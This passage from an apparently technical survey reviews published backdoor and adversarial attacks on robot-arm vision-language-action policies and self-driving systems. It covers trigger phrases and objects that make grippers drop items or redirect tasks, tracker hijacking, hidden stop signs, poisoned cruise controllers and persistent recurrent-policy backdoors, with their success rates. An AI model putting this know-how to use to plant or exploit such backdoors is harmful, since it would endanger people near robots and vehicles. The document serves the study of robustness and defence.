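In *TrapVLA*, Liu and colleagues trained single policies to fail in four ways, each triggered by its own phrase at the start of the instruction. One phrase makes the gripper close before it reaches the object, so it grasps nothing. Another makes it close at a set distance to one side, where it may knock the object over. A third makes it open on the way to the destination, dropping the object. The last makes the arm carry the object to the wrong place and release it there.

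If the robot doesn't correct the mistake, the task score is zero in all four cases, even though the physical outcomes range from an untouched object to a broken one. For example, the score is the same whether the robot gently puts a glass down 10 cm from its plate or drops it on a hard floor and breaks it.

To tell the cases apart, Liu and colleagues record where the hand is when the gripper first makes the relevant change, from open to closed or from closed to open. If $\mathbf e$ is the hand's position at that moment, $\mathbf e_{\text{target}}$ is the proper place for the change and $\Delta$ is the offset chosen by the attacker, the attack succeeds if

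$$\lVert(\mathbf e-\mathbf e_{\text{target}})-\Delta\rVert_1<0.03.$$

In metres, this means the errors along the three axes add up to less than 3 cm. On OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks, the attack met this standard in 87.2% to 99.4% of simulated runs, depending on the tasks and the type of failure.

The criterion specifies precisely how the failure starts but does not cover how the run ends. An arm could close its gripper too early, open it again, pick up the object and finish the task, and the run would still count as a successful attack. An object released slightly early might also land in the right place. Liu and colleagues report task success only for instructions without a trigger, so their high attack success rates show that the wrong movement happened where the attacker wanted it, but not how often the robot recovered. *RePO-VLA* (2026) studies recovery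 by forcing similar errors on policies without a backdoor, including early closing, a slipped grasp and a centimetre-scale offset.

*TrapVLA* also shows that a trigger can be present for longer than the error it causes. The phrase is in the instruction throughout, but in the example that Liu and colleagues work through, only commands 121 to 143 differ from normal. At 20 commands a second, those 23 commands last just over a second. The policy behaves normally until the arm reaches the critical state and then makes its mistake. In the *DropVLA* simulations, the researchers had to time the trigger by switching it on at the right height, whereas an attacker who can plant a phrase in the instruction doesn't need to watch the robot.

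### Redirecting a whole task

To carry out the attacker's task instead of its own, a robot has to approach, grasp, carry and release the object the attacker chose, and each stage depends on the one before. A single wrong command is of little use to the attacker, because the policy has to pursue the wrong goal for the whole task. While it does, feedback helps the attacker, because the policy uses new observations to correct errors on the way to that goal.

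Li and colleagues' attack that reproduces a whole sequence of movements succeeded in 81.5% of runs on LIBERO-Object but only 28.07% on LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks. They attribute the lower rate mainly to the variety of the LIBERO-10 tasks and the small number of demonstrations, so task length may not be the only cause.

Huang and colleagues identified the stage at which such attacks fail. In their LIBERO-Spatial tests, the trigger was an extra cup, and the attack was meant to make the robot pick it up and put it on a plate, whatever its instruction. They divided 500 triggered runs per attack into five stages: coming within 8 cm of the cup, grasping it, lifting it by 5 cm, releasing it, and leaving it stable on the plate for 12 consecutive steps.

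On OpenVLA-OFT, the hand nearly always approached the cup under all three attacks that Huang and colleagues compared. With GoBA, an earlier attack that uses physical objects as triggers, the completion rate fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and release. With Li and colleagues' attack, it fell by 45.0 points between release and stable placement. Huang and colleagues' own attack reached release in 90.2% of runs and stable placement in 86.4%.

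Disrupting the original task takes much less control than completing the attacker's. On LIBERO-Goal, GoBA made OpenVLA-OFT fail its instructed task in 94.2% of runs but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%. Many of the runs that completed neither task left the robot somewhere between the two goals, possibly with an object in its hand. The attacker would count these runs as failures, but they could be just as dangerous to someone standing nearby.

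A successful redirection can also be dangerous. *TMT* shows a GoBA backdoor on a physical arm instructed to put a carrot in a pot. When the trigger, an eggplant, is on the table, the arm instead picks up a knife and moves it towards the middle of the workspace.

### Trials on physical arms

Xu and colleagues also tested the gripper attack on a seven-jointed Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, a variant of π0. The trigger was a blue cube that stayed in the scene throughout, and the tasks involved a cup and pieces of fried chicken. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials.

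The table compares this result with other attacks tested on physical arms. The simulated rates are for the same type of model used in the physical trials, and the *DropVLA* rate comes from a rerun by Li and colleagues.

| Attack | Trigger in the physical trials | Success in simulation | Success on a physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the gripper (*DropVLA*) | Object | 94.0% | 20% of 200 trials |
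| Four set failures (Liu and colleagues) | Phrase | 81.0–98.6% | 93.3–100%, with 30 trials for each failure and task |
| Whole task (Li and colleagues) | Phrase and object | 48.2% | 50% of 200 trials |
| Whole task (Huang and colleagues) | Object | 80.3% | 57.5% of 80 trials |

The trigger was present throughout each of these physical trials, so none of them isolates the effect of a single command or chunk.

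The two attacks that used a phrase did about as well on a physical arm as in simulation, while the two that relied on an object alone did worse. Xu and colleagues attribute the 20% to changes in the cube's position in the camera image as the arm moves. The difference between the attacks fits this explanation, since a phrase doesn't change when the camera moves. In simulation, moving the trigger to the centre of the image almost disabled one of their backdoors, and moving it to the bottom right corner cut its success rate to 85.5%.

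The pattern is only suggestive, because the robots, tasks and criteria all differ. Huang and colleagues' policy also completed only 60% of its normal tasks on the physical arm, compared with an average of 93.2% in simulation, and this general loss of capability could explain the whole fall in the attack's success rate. Still, the *TrapVLA* trials are good evidence that a physical arm is no obstacle to a triggered action once the policy recognises the trigger. With 30 trials per condition, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 90%, which is still far above 20%.

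The meaning of the 20% is unclear because Xu and colleagues don't define success for the physical trials. Li and colleagues report the same rate for the same attack, robot, model and number of trials, so these are probably the same experiments. Li and colleagues define the rate as the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout, but their pictures show an arm letting go of a piece of chicken partway to its destination. Anywhere from a few to all of the roughly 40 successful attacks may have ended in a drop.

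Ordinary failures also make physical trials harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues' trigger disrupted the instructed task in 72 of 80 trials, but 32 of 80 trials without the trigger failed too. The trigger therefore cut task success from 60% to 10%, a large effect but smaller than the 90% disruption rate suggests. This was less of a problem for Liu and colleagues, whose untriggered policy succeeded 93.3% of the time on one physical task and 100% on the other.

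The same problem makes a run-time attack tested by Li and colleagues almost impossible to interpret. They put a printed adversarial patch in front of the Franka arm and report that 42.5% of tasks failed. Their backdoored version of the same model failed 40% of its tasks with no trigger present. If the model attacked with the patch was about as unreliable without it, the patch hardly changed the failure rate. One pictured trial does, however, end with the arm hitting a rubbish bin.

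Some physical demonstrations do not use a backdoored policy. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* shows a low-cost arm whose rubbish sorting is disrupted and then restored on cue, but the researchers scripted these movements. The demonstration illustrates the intended behaviour but is not evidence that a trained policy would produce it.

None of the physical trials in the table counted damage to the objects, which included an eggplant, cups and a toy apple. The scores don't distinguish an object that landed softly from one that broke.

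## Whole-vehicle driving tests of whether a brief error causes a crash

A robot arm's policy sends its output almost directly to the motors, but many self-driving cars divide the work into stages. Detection draws a box around each object it finds in a camera image. Tracking links the boxes across successive images to estimate each object's position and velocity. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. An error in one image affects the car's motion only if it persists through all the later stages. End-to-end systems replace most of these stages with one learned model, which outputs either commands or waypoints, a short list of positions to drive through.

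### How tracking discards a one-frame error

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard tracker, which predicts where each object will be in the next image, matches new boxes to these predictions by overlap, and then corrects its estimates of position and velocity. The tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive images, and deletes a track only after $R$ consecutive images without a match. At 30 images a second, the recommended values are $H=6$ (0.2 seconds) and $R=60$ (2 seconds).

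A false object that appears in one image therefore never becomes a track. If the detector misses a real car in one image, the tracker keeps the car's track and continues it at the same velocity. To erase the car, an attacker has to make the detector miss it 60 times in a row. If the misses were independent, an attack that hid the car in 98% of images would have only a 30% chance of hiding it in a given run of 60.

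The drawback of this protection is that a pedestrian who steps into view gets no track for the first 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

Moving the detected box disrupts the tracker much more easily than erasing it. Jia and colleagues made the detector place the box slightly to one side of the real car. The tracker matched it to the same car and calculated a sideways velocity. Once detection returned to normal, the real box was too far from the predicted position to match. On 20 clips of recorded driving, this took two or three images with a misplaced box on average, and three were nearly always enough. A single such image worked in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the tracker's noise setting. Erasing the box for the same short time worked in at most 25%.

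The false track can also outlast the error, persisting for the full two seconds, while the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds. A parked car could therefore appear to pull out into the road. If the planner responded by braking at 8 m/s² for two seconds, a car travelling at 15 m/s would stop. But the experiments did not include a planner, and a false track that keeps moving sideways might leave the lane sooner. Jia and colleagues also hand-picked the 20 clips as suitable for the attack, so the success rates may not apply to ordinary traffic.

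In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead filled the tracker's memory with false objects, which slowed tracking and made the car react late. In simulated tests with Baidu Apollo, a complete self-driving system, they report a crash rate of about 95% in the abstract but 70% in the introduction, compared with about 30% for earlier delay attacks. Keeping the memory full requires altering many images, so these results don't show whether a brief error can cause a crash.

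### Hidden stop signs and pedestrians in a complete system

The best evidence that a complete system can tolerate detection errors comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed full-size stop signs with patches from three published attacks and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m away to measure how often each of four detectors missed the sign at each distance. They then deleted the sign from a simulated car's detections at the same rates. The rest of the system, which included a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system openpilot, worked normally. The car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

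None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car cross the stop line, although the attacks had success rates of 5% to 71% when measured on the detector alone.

The 71% misdetection rate comes mostly from the short range of the detector, YOLOv2. The rate is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five furthest, from 20 to 45 m, YOLOv2 never found an unaltered sign either. The unaltered sign's average misdetection rate is 66%, so the patch added only about five percentage points. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the contrast between a misdetection rate above 70% and the lack of any effect on the car as a central reason for testing on real hardware. The contrast is real, but smaller than the misdetection rate suggests.

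The outcome depended on whether the car was tracking the sign before it got too close to stop, which at 30 mph was about 15 m away. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected one of the patched signs in 90% of images, so the car was tracking that sign in time to stop.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches for distances from the braking distance up to the furthest point at which the detector finds the sign. They also tested a printed shirt that hides a pedestrian. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line or hit the pedestrian, first with the original attack and then with the redesigned one.

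| Hidden object and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, YOLOv2 | 0%, then 100% | – | – |
| Stop sign, YOLOv3 | 0%, then 40% | 0%, then 100% | – |
| Stop sign, YOLOv5 | 0%, then 10% | 0%, then 80% | 0%, then 100% |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv2 | 20%, then 50% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv3 | 0%, then 50% | 50%, then 100% | 80%, then 100% |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv5 | 0%, then 70% | 10%, then 80% | 60%, then 90% |

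The dashes mark speeds that they left out because the car sometimes ran an unaltered sign too.

The original attacks on stop signs were harmless, but the original shirt caused a collision in 47% of runs on average. One reason is that the shirt worked better than the sign attacks near the braking distance. At 35 mph the car needed about 20 m to stop, and between 20 and 25 m YOLOv5 missed the pedestrian in 37% of images but the patched sign in only 12%.

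The result for stop signs also depended on how hard the car could brake. With the original patch at 35 mph, the car never crossed the stop line when it could brake at 6 m/s². When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 m/s², the car crossed in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another self-driving system. At that limit the car needs 36 m to stop, and at that distance the patch hid the sign almost completely. These trackers also deleted an object's track after missing the object in five or six images, while Jia and colleagues took 60 as standard.

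The simulation may understate the danger of the original patches because it deleted detections at random within each distance range. In real driving, successive images look alike, so misses probably come in runs, and the tracker deletes a track after a run of misses.

All these attacks acted throughout the approach. At 35 mph, a car takes 1.6 seconds to go from 45 m to 20 m from the sign, which is 32 images at 20 a second. A system that stops despite missing the sign in many of those images would also stop if it missed the sign in only one. This is strong evidence that missing a stop sign in one image is harmless, but it doesn't cover a shifted box or a wrong command.

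### Closed-loop tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests confirm that the effect of an error depends on the action it commands. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, put printed patches into the CARLA driving simulator and tested three end-to-end systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane changed the predictions of TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes.

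Two later stages prevented the lane departures. One was a rule that compares the model's waypoints with the next point on the GPS route and steers towards the route if they differ too much. The other was a PID controller, which calculates a command from the current error, its running sum and its rate of change. With the GPS rule switched off, the patch made TCP leave its lane, while NEAT still turned correctly. Wong and colleagues then replaced the predicted steering angle with a constant false one. The cars stayed in their lanes with the rule on but left them with it off, so the controller alone couldn't keep them in lane when the error lasted.

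The GPS rule made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. It doesn't protect against a false stop, because a stopped car is still on its route. A rule that overrode every unexpected stop would be dangerous, since the car might have stopped for a person. But in these tests, a stop counted as an unfinished route, not a crash.

The steering results cover only TCP and NEAT. They omit Rails, which has the least processing between its model and the wheels because it outputs commands directly, without waypoints or a GPS rule.

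*AD²* tested two other end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre simulated route with dense traffic. The attacks added blur, coloured strips or ghost objects to the camera images but did not alter the laser scanner data. They corrupted either every image, every fourth one or every eleventh one. The driving score fell by up to 99%, and intermittent corruption was enough to cause catastrophic failures.

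Even when only one image in eleven is bad, the car receives a bad image every 0.55 seconds, or more than 300 in a three-minute drive. The test therefore shows that good images in between don't always allow the car to recover, but it doesn't show that one bad image would have been enough. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how many cars crashed, because the driving score falls when a car gets stuck too.

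*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, concludes that errors that reach the planner indirectly, such as a misread sign or a wrong prediction, cause braking or a collision only in carefully designed scenarios. For example, one published attack relies on small errors in a parked car's position growing into a large error in its predicted path, but Apollo doesn't predict paths for such stationary objects, so the error would go no further. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) notes that a tracker may reject inconsistent detections, though attacks can break up real tracks and create false ones.

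### Small errors that make a planner crash

A computer can find carefully designed scenarios in which a brief error causes a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest detection errors that would make a simulated car collide. Their planner used a tracker that keeps an object for one second after its last detection, and they tuned the system until it survived 100 random samples of realistic errors in each scenario.

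The search began by removing all detections of another vehicle for one continuous period and making this gap in detections as short as possible. It then restored as many detections as it could, with small errors in position and angle, as long as the car still crashed. The table shows how many missed detections remained in the version of the search that penalised long gaps most heavily.

| Scenario | Missed detections, continuous gap only | Missed detections, with small position errors | Average position error |
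|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in the same lane | 172 | 63 | 55 cm |
| Following a car that overtakes a parked one | 69 | 35 | 5 cm |
| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | 63 | 2 | 21 cm |
| Turning right at a junction | 70 | 6 | 14 cm |
| Turning left across traffic | 48 | 1 | 12 cm |

In the left turn, one missed detection out of 384, combined with the position errors, was enough to cause the crash. The missed detection probably did little by itself, because the tracker would have kept the vehicle for another second. Sadeghi and colleagues noticed that the search often shifted a vehicle's position a little further in successive images, which distorts the tracker's estimate of the vehicle's movement much as the shifted boxes did. The crash therefore came from a coordinated series of small errors rather than from one wrong image.

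The difference between the scenarios fits the idea of critical states. A car turning across traffic has to choose a gap, and a small error about the other vehicle's position can make it choose the wrong one. By contrast, a car following another in its lane gets many chances to correct its distance.

The share of runs that ended in failure dropped quickly when Sadeghi and colleagues added slight random changes to the errors. The failures therefore depended on a precise series of errors, which would be hard to produce with a patch on a real vehicle. But the errors looked ordinary by the usual measures of detection quality, and most scored better than 99% of the detector's results on real driving data, so a good detection score doesn't rule them out.

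### Manoeuvres that trigger a sudden turn or braking

A backdoor in an end-to-end driving policy needs no such precision, because training has linked the trigger to a large wrong action. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the movement of two other cars triggers the victim car to suddenly turn left or brake. They tested it in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where the policy receives distances and speeds and directly outputs steering and throttle. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the car failed to reach its destination when the backdoor was a left turn.

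| Trigger manoeuvre | Easy roads, with / without trigger | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass at the same time | 100% / 0% | 100% / 15% | 100% / 33% |
| One car passes and another overtakes | 100% / 0% | 89% / 21% | 100% / 29% |
| One car brakes and another overtakes | 90% / 0% | 73% / 34% | 56% / 21% |

With sudden braking as the triggered action, the failure rates ranged from 53% to 100%.

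Chen and colleagues report no separate collision rate. Many of the left-turn failures were probably crashes, since the paper describes the car turning left and hitting the roadside in a test of one defence. A car that braked to a stop and never moved again would also count as a failure, even if nothing hit it.

The result is clearest on the easy roads, where the backdoored policy never failed without the trigger. The simulator gives roughly one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 10 for leaving the road. With two cars passing at once, the average score fell from 368 to 8, so most runs must have ended early. The policy had little chance to correct its course, but the wrong turn may have lasted for many control steps. Chen and colleagues don't vary its duration, so the experiment can't show whether one step would have been enough, as it was in the TORCS racing simulator.

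The training method made a large difference. A policy trained by plain imitation failed in 31% of hard runs with the trigger and 35% without it, so the backdoor had no measurable effect on that policy's failure rate.

The trigger can also occur by accident. In recorded American traffic, two cars passed at the same time in 0.13% of passing events, so accidental triggers would not be rare across a fleet of backdoored cars.

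### A cruise controller that amplifies one rhythm

No later stage can filter out a backdoor in the last stage of the chain. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) puts one into adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The attacker altered the recorded driving data used to set the few parameters of two standard types of controller, PID and LQR. LQR chooses its command from several measurements at once, such as distance and relative speed.

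The trigger is a car two ahead of the victim, driven by the attacker, speeding up and slowing down in a rhythm. The car between them, which has a clean cruise controller, copies the movement and passes it on. The simulated cars travelled at 72, 88 or 104 km/h with gaps of 15 or 20 m. The table shows how often the victim hit the car in front.

| Attacker's maximum acceleration or braking | PID, backdoored | LQR, backdoored | Either type, clean |
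|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The clean controllers never crashed under the same manoeuvres, so the backdoor must have caused the difference. But reaching the 100% figure requires fairly hard braking and acceleration, which other drivers might notice.

The attack works because a controller responds more strongly to some rhythms than to others. In a linear model, if the car ahead moves back and forth around its normal position by $a\sin(\omega t)$, the follower's response settles into the same rhythm,

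$$|G(\omega)|\,a\sin(\omega t+\phi),$$

where the gain $|G(\omega)|$ is the amplification at frequency $\omega$ and $\phi$ is the shift in timing. The poisoned data raises the gain at one frequency and leaves the controller stable, so it behaves normally in ordinary traffic. For the backdoored LQR cruise controller the highest gain was 14.3 decibels, which is a factor of about 5.2.

A stable system can reach a gain of this size when repeated disturbances arrive in step with its oscillation. Suppose a swing in the distance between two cars loses a fifth of its size in each cycle. A single disturbance of 1 m shrinks to 0.8 m and then to 0.64 m. If the attacker adds another metre in step with every cycle, the swing grows to 1.8 m, then 2.44 m, and eventually approaches 5 m. At a different rhythm, some of the pushes would partly cancel the swing.

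Burbano and colleagues describe one crash at 72 km/h in detail. The attacker slowed down at the start, sped up after 5.5 seconds and slowed down again after 11 seconds. The victim kept braking for a while after the attacker sped up, then accelerated to 100 km/h just as the traffic ahead was slowing. It began to slow at 12 seconds, which was too late, and hit the car in front with a speed difference of 19.5 km/h.

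No single command caused this crash. Even an acceleration of 5 m/s² changes a car's speed by only 0.9 km/h in a 50-millisecond step, less than a twentieth of the speed difference at impact. A controller running at 20 steps a second issues 240 commands in 12 seconds, and correcting any one of them would hardly have changed the outcome. The effect of a single wrong command of the same size would have faded because the controller is stable.

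Acero, a standard testing tool, nearly missed the backdoor. It searches for dangerous manoeuvres by choosing the attacker's next action at each step to minimise the time to collision. It found one crash in 30 trials on the PID controller and none in 30 on the LQR controller. The successful attack first has to increase the time to collision, which a search that always picks the most dangerous next action will not do.

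The attack tolerates some inaccuracy. Random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² in the attacker's acceleration didn't reduce the number of crashes, and errors of up to 1 m/s² reduced it by 40%. The attack also worked on small robot cars travelling at 1 m/s. The backdoored follower hit the leading robot in 50% of trials when the leader varied its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, and in every trial when the variation was 0.5 or 0.75 m/s, while a follower with the clean controller never hit it.

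Burbano and colleagues also attacked lane keeping, using patches on the road that made the measured lane position oscillate. The backdoored PID car ended up with 62% of its width outside its lane, compared with 43% for the backdoored LQR car and 0% for cars with clean controllers. The comparison is less striking than it seems, because they chose a disturbance just strong enough to make a clean car touch the lane marking. The backdoored PID car strayed about 2.05 m from the centre of its lane, and the clean car about 0.75 m.

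### Which designs filter a single error

A separate tracker filters out errors in which the detector misses or invents an object in a single image. It is less reliable when the detector puts an object's bounding box in the wrong place, because a plausible shift looks like real movement. It also does not protect against a backdoor in the planner or controller, which use the tracker's output. The trigger for such a backdoor can be a real event that the tracker reports correctly, such as a car slowing down.

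In end-to-end systems, the filter is whatever comes after the model. A check against the GPS route can stop a wrong turn, even a lasting one, but it lets a false stop through. A PID controller doesn't necessarily soften a brief error. If its input is wrong by $e$ for one step of length $T$, its command changes by

$$\left(K_p+K_iT+\frac{K_d}{T}\right)e,$$

where $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are the weights for the error, its sum and its rate of change. With $K_p=1$, $K_i=0$, $K_d=0.1$ and $T=0.05$ seconds, the change is $3e$. In the next step the rate-of-change term reverses, and the command is wrong by $-2e$. The two nearly cancel, leaving a net effect of $e$, but the first command that reaches the wheels is three times as wrong as the input.

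Policies that output steering and throttle directly, such as those in the MetaDrive and TORCS experiments, pass a single error to the wheels. Only the car's own dynamics dampen the error, because its speed and direction can't change much in one step. Unless the car is in a critical state, the next commands can usually correct the error.

Designers can add a filter to such a policy, such as the detector in *AD²*, which compares each camera image with the previous one and with the overlapping views of the other cameras. The car can then raise an alarm or stop safely if the images are inconsistent. This method is suited to corrupted images, but it would not detect a trigger made of two real cars overtaking at the same time, because all the images would be genuine and consistent.

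## Whether the wrong behaviour ends when the trigger does

After a trigger disappears, the outcome depends on whether the policy stops issuing wrong actions and whether the system can still recover from their effects. A car may start steering correctly again only after it has begun sliding towards a barrier. A robot arm may keep pursuing an attacker's goal even though it hasn't yet damaged anything. Whether the policy stops depends mainly on the information it uses to choose actions.

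### Policies that use only the current observation

A policy without memory chooses its action at step $t$ from the current observation alone, so $a_t=\pi(o_t)$. Once the trigger has left $o_t$, the policy behaves normally again, but it may still respond badly to the state that the triggered action produced.

Action chunks delay this return. In one test in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, an average of 66.7% of the 50 commands in a triggered chunk matched the attacker's target. That is about 33 commands, or 1.7 seconds at 20 commands a second, and a trigger visible in a single image could cause them all. But chunks also make the policy more likely to miss a brief trigger. If the robot executes all 50 commands before it uses a new image, a trigger visible for one step at a random moment has only a 1 in 50 chance of appearing in an image the policy uses.

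### A changed state that keeps the trigger active

A controller with no memory can keep behaving wrongly if its wrong action preserves the trigger. The backdoored speed controller in *Stop-and-Go* did this by accelerating towards the car in front. A slow robot that stops whenever it sees a patch on the floor could also get stuck. If it stops with the patch in view, the next image contains the patch too, and the robot stays where it is until someone removes the patch. In the gripper attack in *DropVLA*, by contrast, the drop removes the trigger.

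Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, compare earlier backdoors by how long their effects last. An instant effect ends when the trigger does, a persistent one continues after the trigger ends, and a controllable one lasts for a time that the attacker sets. They base the comparison on the attacks' designs, not on new experiments. They list *Stop-and-Go* as persistent in their table but call it an instant backdoor in the text. Both labels make sense, since the controller responds only to current traffic, but its response keeps the trigger present.

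*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a defence against backdoors, avoids the problem by making the trigger's status part of the state. It divides all states into normal and triggered ones, and the policy tries to win in normal states and fail in triggered ones. This covers both a trigger that the policy remembers and one that the traffic keeps active, but the two need different remedies. Clearing the memory would end the wrong behaviour in a policy that remembers the trigger, but it would not help the speed controller, which would observe the trigger again at the next step.

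### Policies that remember the trigger

A recurrent policy has an internal memory that it updates at every step. In a common design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the update of each memory cell is

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the content of the cell, $g_t$ is new content and $i_t$ determines how much of it enters. The forget gate $f_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the share of the old content that remains. A trigger can therefore leave a trace in a single step. If $f_t$ stays at 0.9, the trace halves in about 7 steps. At 0.99, halving takes about 69 steps, and at 1 the trace never fades. The network computes $f_t$ from its input and its previous output, so it can learn in training to keep some information much longer than the rest.

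In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) showed that the wrong behaviour can continue after the trigger disappears. They used an LSTM policy in a grid world, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent had to reach the top right corner without falling into a hole, and could see only the squares next to it. In the run they illustrate, the trigger appeared at step 12 and was gone at step 13, and the agent then walked to the attacker's destination in the top left corner. On the same board without a trigger, it reached the correct corner.

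This is clear evidence that the policy itself had changed. One wrong move on a grid leaves the agent one square off its path, and a policy that had returned to normal could easily have corrected that. To reach the opposite corner, the agent had to keep choosing moves that suited the attacker. Yang and colleagues suggest that a trigger in one camera frame could permanently change a self-driving car's behaviour in the same way, but they didn't test this on a car.

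They also point out that the change in behaviour need not be immediate. A policy could observe the trigger, act normally for a while and misbehave only when it reaches an important decision. A test that ended a few steps after the trigger would miss the misbehaviour.

*TrojanWorld* (2026) describes an attack on agents that learn a model of their surroundings and keep a running summary of what they have observed. The attacker's target was an action with every component set to 0.5. In the two cases analysed in detail, the agent's actions moved close to the target while the trigger was visible and were still associated with the target 16 steps after the trigger disappeared. Older attacks adapted to these agents did not have this lasting effect, so an agent's memory can allow the wrong behaviour to persist but does not guarantee that it will.

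Some policies instead receive a fixed window of recent images. If the window holds four images, a trigger that has left the camera's view stays in the policy's input for up to three more images. The backdoored driving system in *BadDreamer* uses such a window, and its trigger is a rider. Its end-to-end success rate was 86.2% when the rider was in all four images and 64.8% when some of the images could lack the rider. A trigger that appears in only some of the images, such as one leaving the window, can therefore still work. But the lower figure combines cases with different numbers of trigger images, so it doesn't show whether one is enough. The tests were also open-loop, so the system's predicted path never moved a car.

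### Losing a game after a brief trigger

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration with simulated bodies. It trained LSTM policies to control four-legged "ants" and two-legged humanoids in two-player games. The trigger was the opponent briefly standing still, and it was meant to make the victim lose as fast as possible. In most of the games, the opponent stood still at the start.

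| Game | Victim wins, without / with trigger | Victim loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to opposite finish lines, ants | 49.9% / 23.8% | 45.0% / 73.8% | 5.1% / 2.4% |
| Race to opposite finish lines, humanoids | 47.1% / 9.9% | 52.2% / 20.8% | 0.7% / 69.3% |
| One humanoid blocks another's way | 49.9% / 17.0% | 50.1% / 83.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Sumo wrestling, humanoids | 28.1% / 10.9% | 29.7% / 34.4% | 42.2% / 54.7% |

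The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that its loss rate rose by 4 to 33 points, but in the humanoid race the loss rate fell by 31 points because most games became ties. The opponent may have hurt its own chances by standing still. Their baseline comes from games between two normal players, so there is no comparison with a clean victim facing the same motionless opponent. But such an opponent should normally be easier to beat, so the fall in the victim's wins still points to the backdoor.

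They also varied the length of the trigger. In the blocking game, the victim won 27.8% of games after a 5-step trigger, 19.9% after a 10-step trigger and none after a trigger of 30 steps or more. In the ant race, the victim's win rate fell from 40.9% with a 5-step trigger to 5.0% with a 100-step trigger. Gong and colleagues also found that longer triggers did more damage.

The long triggers are weak evidence about persistence. In a sample of 500 games, most lasted 60 to 70 steps and nearly all lasted 40 to 100, so a 100-step trigger would usually outlast the game. (The sample probably came mostly from the humanoid games, since even a policy trained to lose the ant race quickly needed 223 steps on average.) The 5-step trigger is more informative because it left most of the game to be played. But the policy may have lowered its win rate in either of two ways. It may have remembered the trigger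 and continued its losing behaviour, or it may have taken a few wrong steps that knocked the humanoid over before it returned to normal. Telling these apart would require a record of its actions after the trigger ended.

Wang and colleagues believed that one wrong action would not stop the victim from winning, so they chose policies with memory so that a brief trigger would cause a long series of wrong actions. They expected the memory to fade within hundreds of steps at most, so they trained the victim to lose quickly.

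Their belief is plausible for these games, but they did not test it by forcing one wrong action. The policies they trained to lose took an average of 40 to 223 steps to do so, depending on the game. These averages overstate how many wrong actions a loss requires, because a wrestler that has lost its balance may fall whatever it does next, and a race continues until someone reaches the finish line. Chen and colleagues also think the harm accumulates after the trigger. Their defence searches for a better action when the opponent's movement resembles a known trigger, and it raised the victim's win rate in a humanoid game from 35% to 53%. This result suggests that early correction helps, but it does not suggest that a single error is harmless.

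In the TORCS and Hopper experiments, one well-timed wrong step was enough to do serious damage. An attacker who can choose such a moment doesn't need the policy to remember the trigger after it disappears. Memory is more useful when the trigger appears at an arbitrary time, because a policy that remembers it can keep acting wrongly until the machine reaches a critical state.

### Attacks that last for a set time

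An attacker can also train the policy to misbehave for a chosen number of steps after the trigger. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a system that assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines. To measure how closely the actual duration $D$ matched the intended duration $L$, they defined the attack persistence rate as

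$$1-\frac{|L-D|}{L}.$$

An attack that lasted 6 steps instead of the intended 7 would score 0.86. Average scores were between 0.93 and 1.00 for attacks meant to last 3 to 7 steps, so the policy had learned when to stop the attack as well as when to start it.

This experiment involves no physical movement, but it distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the state that behaviour leaves behind. Response times soon returned to normal after an attack, but a second attack shortly after the first caused longer delays. Yu and colleagues explain that the policy had not yet undone the effects of the first attack when the second began. Similarly, after a car stops braking in error, it would remain vulnerable to another error until it regained its normal distance from the car behind.

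Yu and Liu applied the method to simulated driving. The trigger was a manoeuvre by another car, such as speeding up, moving into the victim's lane, slowing down and moving out again. They trained one policy with both memory and attention, and two others with only one of these features each. Attention weighs the importance of each nearby car. The table shows how often each policy crashed within the set duration after the trigger.

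| Road and trigger | Memory and attention | Memory only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first manoeuvre | 100% | 39% | 4% |
| Highway, second manoeuvre | 100% | 33% | 5% |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 98.5% | 79% | 31% |

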